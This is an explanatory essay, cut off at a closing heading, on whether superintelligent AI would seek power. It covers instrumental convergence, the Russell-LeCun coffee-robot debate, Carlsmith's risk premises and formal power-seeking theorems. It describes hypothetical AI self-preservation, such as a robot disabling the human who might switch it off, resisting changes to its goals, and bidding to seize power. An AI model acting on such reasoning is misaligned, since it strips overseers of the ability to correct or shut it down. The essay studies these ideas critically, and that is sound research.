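# Would a superintelligent AI necessarily develop drives toward power or domination?

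## Two meanings of wanting power, and the 2019 exchange between Russell and LeCun

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Since at least 2008, researchers have disagreed about whether such a system would try to gain power over people even if nobody asked it to. Some think almost any goal would give it a reason to. Others think people who fear this are confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate, which go together in some primates but need not in a machine. The two camps often mean different things by "wanting power".

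An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on some goal. Its final goal is whatever it pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else, as a driver buys petrol in order to travel. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, computing capacity and authority over people all add to it, and later work with formal models has produced narrower definitions. An agent can want power purely as an instrument, or it can have a dominance drive, as some social animals do, which is a desire to rank above or control others for its own sake. Unlike a dominance drive, an instrumental desire for power gives the agent no reason to seek control once control stops helping with its goal. But a person who stands in the agent's way may find it hard to tell the two apart.

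People also make stronger and weaker versions of the prediction. The strongest is that a superintelligent AI will necessarily seek power, whatever its goals and however its makers design it. A single workable design without the tendency would refute that. A more modest claim is that AI will seek power by default, unless somebody prevents it. One counterexample would not refute this, and the argument is instead about how hard prevention is and whether developers will bother. Sceptics claim that AI will seek power only if someone builds it to. The classic statements of the worry are about the default, although their wording sometimes suggests necessity.

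### Power as a means: Omohundro, Bostrom and Hinton

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. By drives he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot because nobody thinks of chess as dangerous. He calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, regardless of how engineers build it.

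The reasoning starts from self-improvement. A better algorithm or faster learning raises a system's performance for the whole of its future, so a system with nearly any goal has a reason to want such improvements. Omohundro thought barriers to self-improvement would do little good, since a capable system would treat them as one more problem to solve. A system forbidden to edit its own code might build a second system to run the improved version.

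Omohundro argued that a system about to rewrite itself needs to be clear about its goals, and that this pushes it toward rationality in the economist's sense. An ideally rational agent maximises expected utility, meaning it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. Agents that fall short can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Competition and evolution remove only the inconsistencies that some rival is currently exploiting, but a machine that inspects its own design could look for all of them.

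The next drive is to protect the goal itself. An agent that loves books would do badly, by its present standards, if it let an arsonist turn it into an agent that burns them. Omohundro allowed some exceptions. In the most interesting one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent might give itself a desire for retribution, even though retaliating would set back its other goals, and let others see this desire in order to deter them.

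A chess robot's reasons to seek survival and resources are the easiest to explain. It can't win games once someone has unplugged it. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and a goal that mentions only chess gives no weight to anyone who loses out when the robot takes them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro's later restatement, extends this reasoning to murder. If the robot expects its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it gains a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its chess goal counts against doing so. The robot becomes dangerous because of what the designers left out of its goal, without having any drive to dominate.

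Omohundro attributed these drives to almost every sufficiently powerful system. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses his argument, tests that claim against human beings. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, then humans ought to show the same drives, and in several respects they don't. People are not expected-utility maximisers and seldom work at becoming more rational, so the claim about AIs in general needs further assumptions. This objection seems to weaken the case for a drive toward rationality more than the case for drives toward survival and resources, which people readily pursue. Bostrom has a related doubt about rationality, which is that an agent with somewhat inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them if it never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

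Bostrom rebuilt the case on two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He accepted some weak constraints, such as that a very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and that a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible and doesn't imply that engineers could easily install whatever goal they like.

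The instrumental convergence thesis is about what such varied agents would have in common. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so Bostrom inferred that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He disliked calling them "drives" because the word suggests an urge that tugs at the will. Many people with very different aims in life fill out tax returns, for example, without having a drive to do so.

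Bostrom's list includes self-preservation for any agent whose goal reaches some way into the future, since the agent can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. It also includes keeping one's present final goals, which he thought more fundamental than self-preservation for software, because a program that can copy itself need not care about any particular copy. He also lists better thinking and better technology, which help with most projects but use resources. To caution against overstating their value, he gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a rock. The list also includes acquiring resources, and a modest goal does not obviously remove the reason to acquire more. An expected-utility maximiser with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep spending resources on rechecking the count, so long as it had nothing better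 to do with them. But an agent that lacks efficient technology, or faces rivals of similar strength, might not find further acquisition worthwhile.

Bostrom's list does not include control over people as a separate item. He says at the end that people might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources.

His definition moves from the claim that certain things would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will actually pursue those things. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims, because agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. A catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples are most convincing as support for the first claim, that power would help.

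Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, has brought the argument to its widest audience. At a conference in August 2025, he predicted that smart AI agents would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). He gave a more careful version in September 2026 in an interview with *The Atlantic*, as *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported. Hinton imagined an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would see that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. In his view, control would still be useful to an AI smart enough to avoid that mistake, and a system much smarter than its makers would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".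 In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that a superintelligent AI could easily get rid of humanity, and that the problem would arise if it saw people as an obstacle to what it wanted.

### Power as an end: Zador, LeCun and Pinker

In 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, made the opposing case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They thought people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because intelligence was a route to social dominance among humanity's primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws, which helps an animal achieve its goals but doesn't determine them. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. AI systems never went through natural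 selection, so Zador and LeCun concluded that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

Zador and LeCun use other species to argue that intelligence does not entail a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Because male elephants fight for rank and male orangutans sometimes fight over females, Zador and LeCun suggested that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence. They added that the people who seek powerful positions are rarely the smartest.

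The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same complaint earlier. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. He argued that goals are extraneous to intelligence and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something."

This is a good argument against a built-in dominance drive, and it is enough to refute the idea that high intelligence brings a desire to rule. Oddly, Omohundro and Bostrom would dispute little of it. Bostrom also warned against attributing human passions to machines, and "means and not ends" is very nearly the orthogonality thesis. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things". That is almost the same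 thought as Pinker's, but it alarms Hinton because a machine need not want what is good for people, whereas Pinker takes comfort that a machine need not want to rule.

The animal examples are weaker evidence against the instrumental version than they seem. Zador and LeCun themselves say that male elephants fight because only the strongest get to mate. Dominance wins those elephants something scarce, which is closer to supporting Omohundro's picture than refuting it. And no elephant has ever been able to secure its future by taking control of everything around it, so we can infer little from its restraint about an agent that could.

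### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook at the end of September 2019, and the comments became the best-known direct confrontation between the two views. Ben Pace collected them in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A second copy, Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, also includes some opening remarks. A commenter, Elliot Olds, asked LeCun to address the instrumental argument directly. Olds wrote that an AI with the goal of making money on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with that goal.

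Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, then offered a short proof using a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a choice problem made of states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off first, so its best policy is to press a button that disables the human.

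Russell gave no figures, but if the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off, leaving the human alone yields 0.99 on average and disabling the human yields 1. The robot therefore disables the human for an expected gain of 0.01, without hatred or any survival instinct. "Necessarily" is the right word here, but only inside the model, where disabling the human has no penalty and carries no risk.

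Now suppose that disabling the human has a probability *r* of backfiring, in which case no coffee arrives, and that the designers have built in a penalty *c* for doing it. If *p* is the chance of a switch-off, the robot's expected payoff is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 − *r* − *c* if it disables the human. It therefore disables the human only when *p* is greater than *r* + *c*. Most of LeCun and Zador's later arguments amount to claiming that *r* or *c* will be large.

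Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five replies. The first was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and anyone can turn it off. That is true, but in saying so LeCun concedes that the robot had an instrumental reason to survive until then. His reply also depends on the job being a single cup. A robot might instead have to fetch coffee on a hundred mornings, with a 1% chance each morning that the human switches it off for good before the coffee comes. It would deliver about 63 cups on average if it left the human alone, and 100 if it disabled the human at the start. Even with a 5% risk of losing everything in the attempt, disabling the human would yield 95 cups on average.

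LeCun's main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. In the one-cup case, a penalty of 0.02 for disabling the human is enough, because disabling the human then yields 0.98 and leaving the human alone yields 0.99. Russell's result therefore doesn't support the claim that AI will necessarily seek power. But the penalty has to be large enough. If the human grows suspicious and the chance of a switch-off rises to 10%, leaving the human alone yields only 0.90, and the robot would again choose to disable the human.

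LeCun also thought designers would be incompetent not to include some way of adding new terms to the objective later, much as education and law reshape people's motives. Bostrom's point that an agent has reason to keep its current goals applies here. If the new term would make the robot fetch less coffee, its present objective gives it the same reason to stop the person installing the term as to stop someone switching it off.

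LeCun's remaining replies were about force. He argued that physics limits any machine, and that a smarter one will be larger, use more energy and be easier to attack; a virus can kill a person without being clever. People could also build a second machine only to neutralise the first, and it "will win every time", given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. Both replies raise *r*. If there is even a 5% chance that retaliation stops the coffee, disabling the human yields 0.95, and the one-cup robot leaves the human alone. But a more capable robot will presumably be better at avoiding retaliation, and if the risk falls to 0.5%, disabling the human yields 0.995 and is again the better choice. LeCun's confidence in the second machine also looks misplaced, because that machine would have an objective of its own. Bengio, in his summary of the debate, inferred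 from one of Russell's remarks that armed defensive robots might leave people worse off, since their designers could get their values wrong as well. LeCun answered that he meant something like a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems only.

Zador questioned whether disabling the human was really the "optimal" solution. He argued that a robot that is not omnipotent has to fear retaliation, while an omnipotent one has endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He compared Russell's answer to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a solution anybody would come to first. Russell replied that the solution was optimal in the MDP as he had defined it, and that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Zador was right that the model offers the robot only two choices, while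 real situations offer many. But his forcefield example helps Russell's case, because the forcefield leaves the human unharmed but without control, and a penalty on harming people would not discourage the robot from using it.

LeCun continued to rely on safeguards in his argument. He compared worrying about their absence to predicting deaths from cars without brakes, when nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. He added that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives, because otherwise orangutans would dominate. In Russell's model, an instrumental goal is exactly as strong as its contribution to the final goal. That makes it weak for the one-cup robot, at 0.01 cups, but much stronger for the hundred-morning robot, at 37 cups.

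The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. Richard Mallah answered that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that commercial pressure leads companies to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell replied that people build such machines "all the time". He wanted the field to stop using what he called the standard model of AI, in which a system optimises a fixed, known objective.

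LeCun then said that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years before, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. He meant this as evidence that people notice bad objectives and change them. Russell took it as proof of his own point, that a competent company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example shows clever people choosing bad objectives and later correcting them, but in a system that had no plans of its own to prevent the correction. Whether a superintelligence would have such plans is the point in dispute.

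LeCun's most sweeping statement was that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample. Nobody created fossil-fuel corporations to endanger humanity, but they pursued a fixed objective, profit, and, in his view, outwitted everyone else.

In his summary, Bengio thought the main question was whether people can handle misalignment, meaning AI systems with goals their designers did not intend and would not endorse. He was not sure they could, but he found it reasonable to hope so. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. He also worried that someone might release a dangerous AI out of greed or stupidity even if good safeguards existed, a risk neither side had discussed much.

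One of LeCun's reasons for not worrying no longer holds. In 2019 he wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until someone had the beginnings of a design for one, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with that line. In 2026 Ma reported on a coordinated attack by hundreds of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

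Toward the end, LeCun listed what he thought everyone could accept: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives, must do so when bad effects emerge, and should have an easy way to do it through ordinary interaction. He thought the remaining disagreement was over the risk of accidentally producing a system with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio, who had the last word in Pace's transcript, argued that smarter agents find it easier to exploit the gap between what people asked for and what they meant, and that each such failure does more harm as agents become more powerful. That may leave little time or warning for the corrections LeCun was counting on.

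## Does the usefulness of power show that AI will seek it?

Thorstad uses money to illustrate the gap between finding power useful and seizing it. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to collect his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone goes further and seeks permanent control over humanity, but the argument for an AI takeover holds only if many AI agents would do so.

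### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, breaks the argument into six premises so that readers can see which ones they doubt. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true. Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their own estimates.

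| Premise | Carlsmith | Range among ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 10–90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1–80% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% |
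| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5–95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 50–98% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned readers not to rely on the number, since his low-end and high-end figures for each premise gave answers from about 1% to 40%. Someone who now treats the first two premises as settled and keeps his other figures gets about 10%.

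Twelve reviewers published their probabilities, two of them in a form that does not fit the table. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares, who expected governments and companies to respond incompetently even to clear warnings. Half of the twelve gave 2% or less. A separate group of 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a median estimate of 1%.

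Proportionally, the widest disagreement is over how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. The usefulness of power also matters most to the argument here, because if power helps with nearly every goal, developers will struggle to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to want it. Carlsmith himself was unsure how hard this would be. He thought that training strongly against any power-seeking developers can observe might help a lot, and that deception would have to get past people who were looking for it.

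Thorstad objects that misalignment is too weak a notion to support the argument. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it threatens nobody. To be a threat, a system would have to give far too little weight to humanity losing power, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that loss. He doubts that systems with a good grasp of human instructions will be this badly misaligned. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could identify what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about how an agent with real opportunities would act.

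### What the theorems prove

Informal arguments like these persuaded few sceptics, so some researchers tried to prove that power-seeking follows from goal-directed behaviour. In an early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent divides its resources among regions of the world, and fixed rules determine what resources each allocation produces for the next step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that a result about such a specific environment gives limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

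Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved more general results about Markov decision processes, the kind of model behind Russell's coffee robot. They define the power of a state *s* as:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over possible reward functions *R*, of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward an agent with reward function *R* can expect to collect if it starts from *s*. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

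Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, the power is 9/10. This definition of power is narrower than the everyday one. It measures how well placed an agent is to achieve whatever goal it might turn out to have, and does not require control over anyone else.

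Their phrase "most reward functions" refers to most of the ways of assigning any given set of rewards to different states. If an agent can go left or right, going right might offer a copy of every option on the left plus at least one more worth having. In that case, whenever an arrangement of rewards makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of each left-hand state and its right-hand twin makes right the better choice. Each arrangement that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so left can't be better in more than half of the arrangements. In this sense, keeping options open tends to be optimal. The proof doesn't depend on knowing which reward function the agent has.

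If an agent cares only about the long run and can settle permanently in any one of ten states, including shutdown, it will pick the state it values most. Shutdown comes first in 10% of the possible rankings of those states, and the other 90% favour staying on. Turner and colleagues make the same point with Pac-Man, in which the game ends when a ghost catches the player. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour survival, including ones that look nothing like the game's own scoring.

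Optimal agents don't always head for the state with the most power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3. North-east is still the better move for two thirds of random reward functions, because for them north is a detour. They stress that their theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and are not a proof about superintelligent AI. They conjectured that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they had no theorem about when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes it from others.

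### Dreamland

Thorstad's most telling objection applies the same mathematics to a different environment. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and the world outside still has nine, then 91% of rankings put a Dreamland state first. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would enter Dreamland, where they would do no harm.

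If this conclusion were right, we could remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling the AI about it. The more natural reply is that a sensible agent would see the 91 states as much the same and wouldn't be drawn in by their number. But anyone who gives this reply can no longer rely on counting states. If 91 ways of counting sheep amount to one option, the nine states outside might also amount to fewer than nine. An agent that cares only about whether the coffee arrives has two outcomes to rank, however many states the modeller writes down. The 90% in the ten-state example therefore partly reflects how finely the modeller divided up the world.

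Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about disempowering people. An agent could want to keep its options open and avoid shutdown in order to save the whales. Resistance to shutdown would make an AI that was already trying to disempower people harder to stop, but it doesn't show that the AI would try. This objection seems right about full disempowerment, but it seems to slightly understate the risk of smaller losses of control. The coffee robot takes some control away from a person because it wants to avoid shutdown, and it is unclear how far a more capable robot would need to go.

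His remaining objection is that we learn little about a real agent by shuffling its reward function. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more arrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more dangerous. An AI's goals likewise come from a particular training process, and we learn little about which goals it will produce by counting the possible ones. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

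Turner later became much more critical of his own result. In May 2023 he added a note to an earlier blog post about it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend. He complained that the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. But in training, reward is a signal that changes the system, and the finished system need not have reward as a goal.

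Turner had a higher opinion of a follow-up paper, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), which dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour because trained agents may not come close to it. The paper considered decision-makers ranging from optimal to random and found that many are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting can point the same decision-making process at different goals. A retargetable process seeks power for most settings, much as an optimal agent does for most rewards. Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that this is still a claim about the range of possible goals, not about any particular agent. Clark also describes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents that learn some goal compatible with their training. They concluded by analysis, without testing trained systems, that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

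### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping its present desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and also toward choices that give it more options later. But in a passage that Clark quotes, Gallow concluded that the odds of the agent choosing to promote its own survival are no better than even.

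Gallow holds that if an agent with random desires picks a complete plan in advance and sticks to it, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. Seeking power early opens up more plans, which raises the chance that the agent's favourite is among them. But plans that involve seeking power also tend to have less predictable results, which biases the agent against them. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a case that a commenter had raised. Drawing on Gallow's published work, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

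Clark answers that any goal that takes time to achieve gives an agent a reason to survive, as with the coffee robot, so the argument need not assume random desires. That is correct, but it shows only that staying on would help the agent. It leaves open how the agent weighs that help against everything else it wants. Clark concedes this, writing that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

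### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, and he tries to isolate that truth with as few assumptions as possible. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a set of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. He then imagines an expected-utility maximiser with random goals. Every outcome is equally likely to be a favourite, and any goal is possible as long as the agent cares about something.

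This lets him distinguish three strengths of instrumental convergence. A goal is *weakly* convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves it as the alternative, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1.

In Tarsney's simplest sense, an agent gains power if it can obtain every lottery it could obtain before and at least one new one. Power of this kind is strictly convergent, because extra options can't make the agent worse off and, for some goals, one of them will be better than anything it had. He thinks survival usually gives an agent this kind of power, because an agent that survives can do nothing and get much the same result as if someone had destroyed it. This argument doesn't depend on counting states, so Dreamland doesn't affect it. Gallow's less favourable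 verdict on survival seems to come from treating "the agent does nothing" and "the agent is gone" as different outcomes, either of which a random agent might prefer.

Power is absolutely convergent when it expands the lotteries available to an agent in every direction, as more money, energy or computing capacity might. Whatever the agent wants, it can then get a better lottery than its previous best, and it will accept at least a small risk for the chance to do so.

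Few real choices are that simple, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore tries treating outcomes as interchangeable, so that a set of lotteries counts as larger if it contains a relabelled copy of the other set. But power defined this way is only weakly convergent, and the Dreamland problem returns, because 91 ways of counting sheep contain a relabelled copy of any nine outcomes. Requiring the copy to lie strictly inside the larger set restores strict convergence but ranks fewer situations.

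He then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8.3% each. An agent that values one disastrous outcome at 0 and all others at 1 can expect a value of 1 in the first situation and about 0.92 in the second. An agent that values one favourite outcome at 1 and all others at 0 can expect about 0.11 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Which situation gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on its goals, but the argument was supposed to work without our knowing them.

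The problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an expected-utility maximiser, no situation is better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is most predictive for AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power. It may predict little about systems in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

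Even then, an agent has to compare a bid for near-absolute power with leaving people in charge. Suppose a successful bid brings the agent's best outcome, worth 1, and a failed bid brings its worst, worth 0. If leaving people in charge is worth 0.6 to the agent, it should make the bid once its chance of success passes 60%. If that value is 0.95, the chance has to pass 95%. Greater capability raises the chance of success, so a superintelligent AI could have reason to seize power when weaker systems would still cooperate. A strong enough aversion to seizing power would prevent the attempt, and Tarsney allows that an AI might have one.

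More power for an AI doesn't automatically mean less for people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, and he leaves open exactly when a random agent would benefit from disempowering others. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the idea that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. A state that seeks power need not obliterate its competitors, since it may place some value on the welfare of the people who live in them. But an AI that gives people's welfare only a little weight will leave them alone only while doing so barely hinders its other goals.

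## Must a capable AI pursue far-reaching goals, and can it be designed not to seek power?

Gallow and Tarsney both describe ideally rational agents, and Tarsney assumes that his agents maximise expected utility. We can therefore infer little from their results about other kinds of AI system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to warn of an AI takeover, argues that any sufficiently powerful system will behave like an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its makers intended.

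### Money pumps and what they prove

Yudkowsky's argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) starts from circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller. Suppose an agent prefers onion pizza to mushroom, mushroom to pineapple and pineapple to onion, and will pay a cent to swap its pizza for one it prefers. Starting with pineapple, it pays a cent for mushroom, another for onion and a third to get pineapple back. It now has the pizza it started with and three cents less. A trader could repeat these swaps until the agent ran out of money, which philosophers call a money pump.

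Yudkowsky uses arguments about risk to conclude that an agent that never wastes resources acts as if it assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and maximised expected utility. Strong optimisation removes waste, so a powerful enough AI should look like an expected-utility maximiser from the outside, however it works inside.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this conclusion is nearly empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if we assign 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches at each moment and 0 to every other history, yet it never gathers resources or stops anyone from unplugging it. The pizza buyer is also coherent if it enjoys swapping. We can call its three cents wasted only if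 we assume that it cares about nothing but pizza and money. Predicting that an AI will gather resources therefore requires a premise about what the AI cares about, which can't be derived from the money pump.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes an earlier step in the argument. The standard theorem, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Many people's preferences are incomplete. Someone may be unable to choose between a week in the Alps and a week by the sea, and still be unable to choose when the Alps trip comes with an extra $10. If they were exactly indifferent between the two trips, the extra $10 would make them choose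 the Alps.

Such a person could lose $10 by swapping the Alps plus $10 for the sea, then the sea for the Alps alone. They can avoid this by never taking an option they rank below one they have already turned down. Thornley concludes that there is no theorem that an agent must complete its preferences to avoid wasting resources. He has also tried to base a safety design on this idea. An agent that ranks runs of equal length, but has a gap between any longer run and any shorter one, might have no reason to use resources to delay its shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose in roughly this way. It is much less clear that the gap would last in a system that learns and plans across many tasks.

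Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely less on theorems in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "wanting" to describe behaviour, so a chess program wants to win in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead toward winning, whatever its opponent does. They argue that hard tasks are full of unforeseen obstacles, so training that rewards success at them will favour systems with the same persistence. They add that developers grow these systems rather than design them, and that what a system ends up wanting will differ from what its training rewarded. For example, evolution rewarded people for finding calories, and people now enjoy sweeteners that contain none.

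This version avoids Shah's objection, since a twitching robot doesn't finish hard tasks. But it doesn't show how far-reaching a capable system's goals will be. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo treats goal-directedness as a set of traits that come in degrees. One of these is scale, and a system can plan very well while caring only about something small or short-lived. The coffee robot has far less reason to disable the human if each morning it cares only about that day's cup.

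In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that much useful goal-directed behaviour could come from "weak pseudo-agents", systems that tend toward a goal without pursuing it consistently. Businesses want work done, but it's not obvious that they want a utility maximiser to do it. She also thinks that for many realistic goals, taking over the world would require an absurd amount of effort. She compares AI systems to corporations, which can do things no individual can and have goals that don't quite match society's. The argument for AI takeover seems to imply that corporations should have disempowered everyone by now. In 2019 Russell had used fossil-fuel corporations as evidence for the opposite view. Neither comparison settles much, because a corporation is made of people, who can refuse orders and would suffer from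 a catastrophe too.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument survives, but only as a conditional claim. If developers want a system to finish long projects in an unpredictable world, they have to make it persistent, and a persistent system with a long project has some reason to avoid interruption. No theorem about rationality requires anyone to build such a system or implies that its goals will extend beyond the project, so developers have room to design systems differently.

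### Services in place of an agent

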